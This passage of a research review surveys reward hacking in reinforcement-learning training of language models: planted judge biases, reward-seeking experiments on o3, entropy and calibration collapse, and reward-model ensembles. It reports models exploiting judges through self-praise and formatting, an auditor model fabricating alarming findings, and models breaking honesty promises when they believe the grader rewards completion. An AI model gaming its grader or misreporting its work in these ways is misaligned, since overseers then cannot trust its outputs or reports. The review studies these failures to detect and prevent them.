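The formula assumes that the reference policy stays fixed. If each round of training uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the exponentials multiply. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β), which is what a single round with a penalty of β/k would produce.

With β = 0.1, a score difference of 0.05 gives odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour of the higher-scoring response after one round, 148 to 1 after ten and 22,026 to 1 after twenty. As the rounds continue, almost all the probability moves to the responses with the highest proxy reward, and the outputs lose variety. If an evaluator error produced those top scores, the policy ends up repeating the error, even though each round kept the policy close to the previous one.

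Training without a KL penalty has a similar weakness. GRPO's clipping rule restrains each update relative to a recent version of the policy, so it does not limit how far the policy moves over the whole of training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in image generators. Some training methods for these models periodically move the reference towards the current model, because a fixed reference becomes less useful as training proceeds. If the reference follows too closely, the model drifts and can exploit flaws in the reward. The paper's remedy includes an extra KL penalty towards the original pretrained model.

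Repeated tilting resembles natural selection, so the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) forecasts its effects with a replicator equation inspired by population genetics. The equation combines how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning with its selective advantage under the reward. The researchers fitted one learning constant to a single run and compared the predicted reward gains with the results of 318 post-training runs. The equation also predicted whether a misbehaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions. The researchers used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed template-heavy answers and unnecessary formatting.

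### Planting a known bias in a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a single known bias to the reward. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses two judges:

proxy reward = clean score + α × bonus

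The first judge graded the response against a rubric and gave the clean score. The second checked for the planted feature and gave a bonus of 1 if it found it and 0 otherwise. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and α was 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean score served as a proxy for gold reward, though it also came from a language model with biases.

The researchers used GRPO to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical ones. For each dataset they planted four biases, one per run:

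- The lexical bias rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a "feel free" closing on HealthBench.
- The tone bias rewarded blessings and reassuring closings.
- The self-praise bias rewarded statements about how good the response was.
- The format bias rewarded a fixed structure, which on VerInstruct had three parts.

The policy exploited the feature in six of the eight runs. In those six, the proxy reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The policy did not exploit tone on VerInstruct or format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in the time available.

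To find when exploitation began, the researchers tracked the average gap between proxy reward and clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the planted feature. They counted exploitation as having begun when both measures passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and took the most common result as the onset. The onset ranged from step 68 to step 478.

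The effect on quality also varied. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7, and training on VerInstruct without a planted bias raised this to 33.3. The policies that exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, self-praise lowered the score from the original model's 42.8 to 36.1. Policies with the lexical and tone exploits scored 44.4 and 43.2, better than the original model but worse than the 47.4 reached without a planted bias. A policy can therefore exploit its judge and still improve, which makes the exploit easier to overlook.

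A general benchmark may also miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of responses, the VerInstruct policy that praised itself scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the evaluator favours some of the same patterns.

### Which biases the policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues call the ease with which training finds a bias its discoverability, and measure it by the onset step. They propose that a policy finds a bias sooner when the biased feature tends to occur in responses that also succeed at the task. They measure this association with an odds ratio:

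OR = [P(B | T) / (1 − P(B | T))] / [P(B | not T) / (1 − P(B | not T))]

B means that the response contains the feature, and T means that it completes the task, with a clean score above 0.5. Suppose that 10 of 100 successful responses praise themselves, and 17 of 100 unsuccessful ones do. The odds are 10/90 and 17/83, so the ratio is 0.54. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. The researchers calculated the ratios from the first 60 steps, before any run had reached its onset:

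| Dataset and bias | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Lower ratios generally go with later onsets. The proposed explanation is that training on the task itself reinforces features that accompany success, making them more common, while features that accompany failure are reinforced less or become rarer.

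Six settings are weak evidence for this pattern. If the ratios were unrelated to the onsets, an ordering that fits at least this well would still occur about once in 34 times. The two lowest ratios both belong to self-praise, so the pattern may reflect something else about that bias. Among the three earliest onsets, the latest of the three has the highest ratio.

The effect also seems too small to explain why self-praise took four to seven times as long to emerge as the lexical and tone biases. If we simplify by scoring every success 1 and every failure 0, an odds ratio of 0.57 would mean that self-praising responses scored at most 0.14 lower on average, whatever the overall success rate. That is small beside a bonus of 0.5.

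How often the untrained policy produces the feature may matter more, because a bonus can't reinforce something the policy never writes. The researchers point to rarity in the two settings without exploitation. The exposure score starts from how often the feature occurs, but the odds ratio doesn't measure this, since a feature found in one response out of 10,000 can have a ratio of 1.

In further runs with α set to 0.3, 0.5 and 1, a larger bonus led to earlier discovery, but biases with lower odds ratios still emerged later than those with higher ones. The pattern is therefore less likely to depend on one bonus size, but these runs tested no new kinds of bias.

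### How fast exploitation grows

Wang, Hao and colleagues define exploitability as how quickly a policy's use of a feature grows once it has found the bias. In five of the six exploited settings, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, where the onset also depended most on the choice of thresholds.

The researchers suspected that a small model found the required format difficult to produce. They tested this by asking the untrained Qwen3-4B for each feature outright, in 300 trials per bias, and having the biased judges check the results:

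| Bias | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Lexical | 100% |
| Tone | 98.7% |
| Self-praise | 95% |
| Format | 66% |

If the policy often fails when it attempts the format, the failed attempts earn no bonus, so training reinforces the format less reliably. This explanation is plausible, but only one exploited setting involved a difficult feature, so the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effects of that setting's other peculiarities.

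The size of the bonus made surprisingly little difference. On VerInstruct, the share of responses with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. This may be partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which cancels the size of the bonus when the bonus accounts for most of the difference within the group.

How easily a model can produce a feature when asked is a poor guide to how soon it will discover that feature in training. The untrained model could praise itself on request 95% of the time, but on VerInstruct, it took 177 more training steps to discover self-praise than to discover the much harder format.

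### The proxy compression hypothesis

CHERRL shows what happens after someone plants a bias, but not why evaluators have biases to begin with. Wang, Tian and colleagues offer a general account in their proxy compression hypothesis. The true quality of a response depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses them into one score:

score = C(features)

An evaluator can give different responses the same score, and a set of such responses is called an equivalence class. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might both earn full marks. One hypothesis attributes exploitation to this compression of different responses into one score, together with optimisation pressure and the mutual adaptation of policies and evaluators.

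Evaluators are already known to lose information, so the hypothesis needs to predict something more. Compression alone doesn't favour exploits. Under exponential tilting, two responses with the same score keep their starting odds relative to each other. Suppose the starting policy produces a valid proof 1% of the time, a fabricated one 9% of the time and other responses 90% of the time, and the evaluator scores both kinds of proof 0.5 higher than the rest. With β = 0.1, the share of valid proofs rises to 9% and that of fabricated ones to 85%. There are still nine fabricated proofs for every valid one, but fabricated proofs now make up most of the output because they were easier for the starting policy to produce.

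The more informative part of the hypothesis is therefore Wang, Tian and colleagues' argument that optimisation moves policies into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to obtain there. This predicts that policies will take the easiest route to a given score. The slow growth of the format exploit in CHERRL fits the prediction. The late discovery of self-praise fits only if "easy" refers to what the policy already tends to write, not what it can write on request. Without a measure of difficulty chosen in advance, almost any exploit could count as the easy one.

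A case from Anthropic illustrates the idea of equivalence classes. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden problems. They first rewarded it with a score for how concerning its findings were, then with a binary reward in tests where the target model had a planted behaviour. The policy exploited both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. The evaluators rewarded reports of problems without reliably checking the investigations behind them.

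The hypothesis is weaker if it means that retaining more information always makes an evaluator safer. Huang and colleagues tested a fine-tuned verifier that was more accurate than the original on a fixed test set, but it was the one that the policy exploited. Exploitation also doesn't require responses to share a score, as the three-response example for Skalse and colleagues' theorem showed. The amount of information lost matters, but so do the size of the scoring errors and how easily the policy can reach them.

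The claim about mutual adaptation is harder to test because both sides change. An extreme case is a model that grades itself. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had Qwen3.5-2B rate its own answers from 0 to 9, without criteria, during 600 steps of GRPO. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models behaved differently. One called its answer "a full Band 10/10", while others claimed human-like feelings or wrote strings of hyphenated words. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, but the varied results suggest that chance can help determine which blind spot a policy settles on, at least when the model is its own only grader.

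Wang, Tian and colleagues also expect exploitation to escalate as policies become more capable. They suggest that a policy may first amplify surface features such as length or flattery, then produce reasoning that looks right but didn't lead to the answer. More capable policies may manipulate the judge or tamper with the tests and tools that supply the reward. Testing whether capability determines this order would require training policies of different abilities on the same task and against the same judge, because changing either also changes which exploits are available.

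### The grader as a target

A favourite word may work with only one grader. A more general strategy is to work out what the current grader rewards and then provide it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

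Meinke (2026) explains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. An agent that spins in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game is hacking its reward without any concept of a reward. A coding model may consider faking its test results, but solve the problem properly because it concludes that a grader would notice. That model is reward-seeking, but it behaves as intended.

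For this reason, when the grader rewards what the developers want, ordinary behaviour can't reveal whether a model is seeking reward or following its developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite messages. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders at OpenAI who valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

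They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewarded completion | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

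The later version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewarded completion changed little. The documents about a grader that rewarded honesty made the model far more honest. Its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. In the earlier version, both sets of documents made the model break the promise less often, probably because both drew attention to honesty.

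A broader test used harmless coding-style preferences, such as double quotes, across 14 coding evaluations. As training continued, models increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. This control suggests that the models had not simply become more responsive to any instructions in the documents.

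Exploiting rewards may also strengthen a model's tendency to follow the grader's supposed preference. Another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted its behaviour towards that preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this comparison to show why the results differ.

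One possible factor is the variety of the training tasks. *Physics of RL* explores this in a mathematical toy model, where a policy can solve each task through a local skill or by first reasoning about the reward. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, and some of the improvement transfers to other tasks. If a fixed budget of 1,000 updates covers 100 unrelated tasks, each local skill gets about 10 updates, but a strategy that transfers fully can benefit from all 1,000.

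In simulations, more varied training favoured reward-seeking if reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be before it dominated. The model assumes that improving a local skill doesn't help a reward-seeking policy, which is probably unrealistic, and that every response either is or isn't reward-seeking. A commenter on the post points out that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking, so varied training could favour useful general skills for the same reason. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions behind reward-seeking also make a wider family of related motivations plausible.

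Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues argue that these measurements give researchers a shared basis for testing qualitative arguments about how traits spread. If greater variety does favour reward-seeking, adding new tasks and graders could remove exploits that work on only one of them but strengthen the tendency to look for whatever the next grader rewards.

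## What happens to the policy's own uncertainty?

Training that concentrates a policy on whatever its grader rewards also changes how uncertain the policy appears. Its outputs may become less varied, and its confidence may stop matching its accuracy. These changes often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a policy that spreads its guesses evenly over ten options but reports 90% confidence in each still has varied outputs but is badly calibrated.

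Developers usually track variety through the average entropy per token, which is easy to log. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 97.4% and 2.6% has an entropy of 0.12 nats. Whole responses can still differ a great deal at this level, because 0.12 nats per token adds up to 48 nats over 400 tokens. However, much of that variety may be in the wording, with every response using the same solution.

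### Why one good answer crowds out another

Maximising average reward can favour one of several equally good answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* shows this in a simple model where the policy chooses among a few outcomes and gradient ascent adjusts a score for each. The relative odds of outcomes i and j then change at this rate:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

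Here p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. The equation multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, so a common outcome gains probability faster than a rare one with the same reward.

Suppose that a policy gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The average reward is 0.4, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.6, but the log odds of A over B grow at a rate of 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12. Solving the equations for the rest of training gives:

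| Wrong answer | Answer A | Answer B | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 10% | 3 to 1 |
| 10% | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 |
| 1% | 95% | 4% | 24 to 1 |

The paper calls this collapse inevitable and describes exponential growth in the odds. This is too strong when the rewards are equal, because the advantages of both correct answers approach zero as the errors disappear, and the drift slows down. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar overstatement in saying that any optimal policy puts all its probability on one correct response. Every mixture of correct responses earns the same maximum reward, so variety disappears because of the path training takes to that maximum.

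A KL penalty can stop the drift. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds under exponential tilting, so A would stay three times as common as B. But the penalty can't make B more common relative to A at any strength.

Experiments show the same narrowing. In a grid task from the mode-collapse paper, two destinations earned equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO found both early but ended up at the destination with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. The researchers then divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group, which cancels the multiplication by probability. With this change, the policy kept visiting both destinations. On puzzles with many valid solutions,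 the same change raised the share of solutions the policy found from 16% to 44% in causal inference and from 32% to 90% in three-dimensional reconstruction. These results support the proposed cause. However, the correction protects any outcome that earns a reward, including an exploit.

In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found a matching pattern at the level of single tokens. A policy samples its most probable tokens most often, so positive advantages mainly reinforce tokens that were already likely. Entropy ended at 0.015 when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and at 0.88 when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantages.

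### When every response earns the same reward

GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group, so a policy whose responses all get the same verdict has little left to learn from. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how much difference to expect. If each of g responses independently earns a reward of 1 with probability p, and 0 otherwise, then:

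expected variance within a group = p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

To derive this, let m be the share of the group that earns the reward. The variance within the group is m − m². On average, m equals p and m² equals p² + p(1 − p)/g, and subtracting the second from the first gives the formula.

A group carries no signal at all if every response passes or every response fails, which happens with probability pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ. For groups of eight:

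| Probability of reward, p | Expected variance | Groups with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.017 | 85% |
| 0.083 | 0.067 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.079 | 43% |
| 0.99 | 0.0087 | 92% |

The expected variance is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. The signal becomes rarer, but the remaining updates stay large because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. At p = 0.99, most groups that still carry a signal contain one rejected response, with an advantage of −2.65.

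When a policy is trained against a learned evaluator, p is the rate at which the evaluator accepts responses, correct or not. Once the policy uses a successful exploit in nearly every response, training has almost no signal left to correct the policy.

Aphale and Liu observed a loss of signal at the other extreme, where nearly every response fails. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 coding problems for between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs, or passes through the data. Each version then received the same 400 steps of a GRPO variant, with unit tests (programs that check whether code works) supplying the reward. The researchers measured pass@1, the probability that a single response is correct, and pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten is. The results are averages over three runs:

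| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 |

The version with the best pass@1 before reinforcement learning had the lowest peak pass@1 during it. The researchers attribute this to a self-reinforcing cycle. Long fine-tuning leaves the policy with low entropy, so its responses are nearly identical. Most groups of responses then get uniform rewards, which leave the policy without enough signal to recover. In the version fine-tuned for 5.8 epochs, pass@1 fell from 0.085 at step 50 to 0.020 at step 200. With a pass@1 of 0.020, about 85% of groups would provide no learning signal.

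This cycle explains the policy's failure to recover better than it explains the decline. Before GRPO, that version's pass@1 implied that only about 19% of groups would lack a signal, and such groups don't push the policy towards worse answers. The results for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B fit this account, since its pass@1 began between 0.35 and 0.41 and all four of its versions improved slightly. But that model is also larger than the Qwen model and from a different family.

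Other results suggest that entropy is only part of the explanation. Label smoothing raises entropy by spreading some probability evenly across the vocabulary. In a single run, it lifted pass@1 to 0.600 before GRPO, but pass@10 then peaked at just 0.214. The gap between versions was also much narrower in a separate test after training, which used 128 samples per problem. Pass@10 was 0.597 for the version with 1.0 epoch and 0.553 for the one with 5.8.

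The reward in this study came from running the code, so there was no learned evaluator to exploit. A policy's entropy and performance can therefore collapse together without exploitation.

### When confidence exceeds accuracy

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). It groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. If 80 answers have 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and 20 have 50% confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18. Positive calibration error counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so here it is 0.16.

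Reinforcement learning can worsen overconfidence even when the reward is correct. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its positive calibration error on a competition test rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though its accuracy improved. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that a reward based only on correctness does not depend on confidence, so a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the policy is doubtful or certain.

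Jin and colleagues linked this problem to the loss of entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and compared the average log probability per token of its correct and incorrect responses. Before training, the model generally gave correct responses a higher probability than incorrect ones. After training, both were more probable and the gap was narrower, so the model's confidence was a less reliable guide to which answers were correct.

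The researchers then varied entropy directly by adding an entropy bonus or penalty to the training objective. Overconfidence and entropy loss were both worst in the run that penalised entropy, milder under ordinary GRPO and mildest with the largest entropy bonus. Because they manipulated entropy themselves, this is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated models, but it rests on four settings. The measure is also indirect, because it shows how well probability separates right from wrong responses, and a model could separate them well while being overconfident about both.

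If a correct reward can damage calibration, one that favours false answers might damage it more. Sahoo (2026) tested this in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The experiment compared three versions of Qwen3-8B:

- The base model received no further training.
- The neutral version learned from 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.
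- The sycophantic version went through 750 steps of GRPO. It earned 1 point for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, 0.2 for hedging and −1 for contradicting it, plus up to 0.5 for confident language.

All three then answered the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Sahoo measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its top answer.

| Version | ECE | Largest gap in any bin | Accuracy |
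|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.097 | 0.199 | 55.6% |
| Neutral | 0.099 | 0.213 | 53.9% |
| Sycophantic | 0.103 | 0.223 | 54.9% |

The sycophantic version had the highest ECE, but only by 0.006 over the base model (p = 0.38) and 0.005 over the neutral version (p = 0.41). If sycophancy training had no effect, chance alone would produce differences this large about 40% of the time. The study therefore doesn't establish the collapse in its title, and Sahoo acknowledges that the effect is not statistically significant.

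The experiment doesn't rule out a larger effect either. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance weakened the intervention. Ordinary multiple-choice questions may also miss overconfidence that appears only when a user proposes a wrong answer.

Sahoo also fitted a correction to each model's option probabilities on 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 800. This reduced the ECE to 0.042 for the sycophantic version, 0.037 for the neutral one and 0.060 for the base model. Sahoo interprets the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as lasting damage from the sycophantic reward. But after the correction, the sycophantic version was better calibrated than the base model, which had not been trained with that reward.

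### Is low entropy evidence of exploitation?

A policy that repeats an exploit often has low entropy, but low entropy doesn't show that a policy is exploiting its reward, because entropy also falls when the reward is correct. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 with six methods, using a rule-based check of the final answer. Under GTPO, a variant of GRPO, entropy dropped close to zero early in training. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark still rose from 48.6% to 61% for the smaller model and from 36% to 71% for the larger one.

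Performance sometimes rises so regularly as entropy falls that researchers have fitted a formula to the relationship. *No Free Lunch* (2025) cites R = −a exp(H) + b, where R is performance and H is entropy. However, the relationship isn't general. Across the many training methods that Jin and colleagues compared, final entropy ranged from 0.015 to 0.88, while average accuracy on mathematics stayed between 42% and 46%.

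Entropy can fall even when the reward carries no information. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, rewarded responses at random and found that GRPO's clipping rule still made the policy more deterministic. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, report that many training algorithms naturally reduce entropy and that numerical precision significantly affects it.

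Exploitation can also raise entropy for a time. Chen and colleagues explain that, without clipping, rewarding previously unlikely responses flattens the distribution. If the share of responses containing an exploit rises from 1% to 50%, the entropy of whether a response contains it grows from 0.06 to 0.69 nats, and returns to 0.06 only when the share reaches 99%. An alarm based on falling entropy could therefore fail to trigger until most responses contain the exploit.

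Yu and colleagues show what a single entropy figure hides. For complete responses Y and a pass-or-fail reward R, where p is the probability of passing, they split entropy exactly into three parts:

H(Y) = H(R) + p × H(Y | pass) + (1 − p) × H(Y | fail)

The first part is uncertainty about whether the response will pass. The others measure the variety among passing and failing responses. Suppose that a policy starts with eight equally likely responses, four of which the evaluator accepts. Its entropy is 2.08 nats. Very different changes can reduce this to 1.39:

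| Responses after training | Entropy (nats) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Four accepted responses, equally likely and all correct | 1.39 | The policy stopped making errors |
| One correct response half the time, four rejected ones sharing the rest | 1.39 | The policy lost three correct responses and kept its errors |
| Four accepted responses, equally likely and all exploits | 1.39 | The policy learned to exploit the evaluator |

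Splitting the entropy by reward distinguishes the second case from the other two, but it can't separate correct answers from exploits, because the evaluator accepts both. To tell those apart, developers need an independent judgement of the accepted responses.

Yu and colleagues also grouped valid solutions by strategy. The models trained with GTPO kept about 84% and 86% of their original variety of correct strategies, the least at each model size. They were also the least likely to solve a problem within 64 attempts, at 85.6% and 89.6%, compared with 92.8% and 94.8% before training. Narrowing can therefore do harm that single-attempt accuracy doesn't reveal, though each method had only one run per model size.

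Some developers track entropy and reward together to detect collapse. *Long-MDR* (2026), which describes the training of research agents, identifies collapse only when reward plateaus during a sustained fall in entropy. The developers then return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with a stronger entropy bonus. This rule works for a policy that has stopped exploring too soon, but it would miss many cases of exploitation, where the proxy reward keeps rising as entropy falls.

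Checking a sample of the policy's current responses against gold reward gives better evidence. Suppose a policy gives its answers 95% confidence, the evaluator accepts 95% of them, and an independent check finds that only 60% are right. The calibration error is zero if a developer treats the evaluator's verdicts as the truth, but 0.35 when measured against the independent check. A developer can detect a gap this large with few labels, since an accuracy of 60% measured on 100 random responses has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

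Overconfidence alone doesn't establish exploitation, as the experiments with correct rewards show. Whether the evaluator accepts the confident errors is more informative. Training reinforces the errors it accepts, whereas a policy whose errors are rejected is poorly calibrated but gains no reward from being wrong. An evaluator that makes only random mistakes should accept a roughly constant share of wrong answers throughout training, so a rising share suggests that the policy is learning which errors the evaluator accepts.

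That rise could also mean that a more capable policy makes subtler mistakes, which are harder for any evaluator to catch. To test for a specific exploit, developers can remove the suspected feature from a response, leave the rest unchanged and score it again. If the proxy reward falls across many such edits while the gold reward stays the same, the feature was raising the proxy reward without improving the answers.

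## Does disagreement between evaluators reveal exploitation?

Independent checks of quality are expensive, so developers train several evaluators and distrust a response when their scores differ. If the evaluators make different mistakes, a response that exploits one evaluator's mistake should get lower scores from the others. The method fails when all the evaluators make the same mistake, because developers then take their agreement as a sign that the score is reliable.

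### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into a single reward:

Mean: reward = average score

Worst-case: reward = lowest score

Uncertainty-weighted: reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

The coefficient λ sets how heavily the third rule penalises disagreement. The following invented scores from three reward models show how the rules differ, with λ = 0.5:

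| Response | Scores | Mean | Worst-case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| B, exploits one reward model | 0.2, 0.4, 3.6 | 1.40 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| C, exploits all three | 1.7, 1.8, 1.9 | 1.80 | 1.7 | 1.80 |

The mean rule ranks B above A because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other two rules rank A above B, and all three rank C first.

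Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelling the comparisons. They trained five 44-million-parameter proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, which set the starting values of the output layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

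In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles achieved a final gold reward about 30% higher than a single reward model did when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when labels were noisy. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules showed no overoptimisation, while the mean rule showed it only with noisy labels.

Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, for which the researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method than GRPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance significantly.

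### Exploits that every member rewarded

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion. Their dialogue and summarisation data came from human annotators, not a gold model. They also varied the ensemble members more deeply. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

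The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when choosing one of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time, in both dialogue and summarisation.

That diversity helped in best-of-n selection of summaries. A larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the selection, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90% with one that varied the pretraining seed. The mean rule was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule was generally worse.

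However, every ensemble still had exploits that its members rewarded together:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50% under the ensemble and under three of its five members. In the human comparisons, lists made up roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers.
- In summarisation, summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest sequence of characters they shared with the source.
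- In a task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well for examples near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation moves the policy there, and all the ensemble members may extrapolate in the same direction.

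The choice of outside judge also affected how much exploitation the researchers detected. The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble. When they instead used PaLM 2, a separate language model, to compare responses, they found more cases where quality fell as KL divergence grew.

### How well disagreement predicts error

In an earlier paper, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) directly tested the link between disagreement and error. They trained one reward model on a full dataset of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then used it to label data for an ensemble, so they could calculate the ensemble's exact error on each comparison.

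The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members did not reliably identify which predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving also used disagreement between ensemble members to choose which 4,096 comparisons to label for training. The resulting reward models were no more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen comparisons. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they had all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found an advantage in using different pretraining seeds, which supports this suspicion but doesn't show that such ensembles can identify their own errors.

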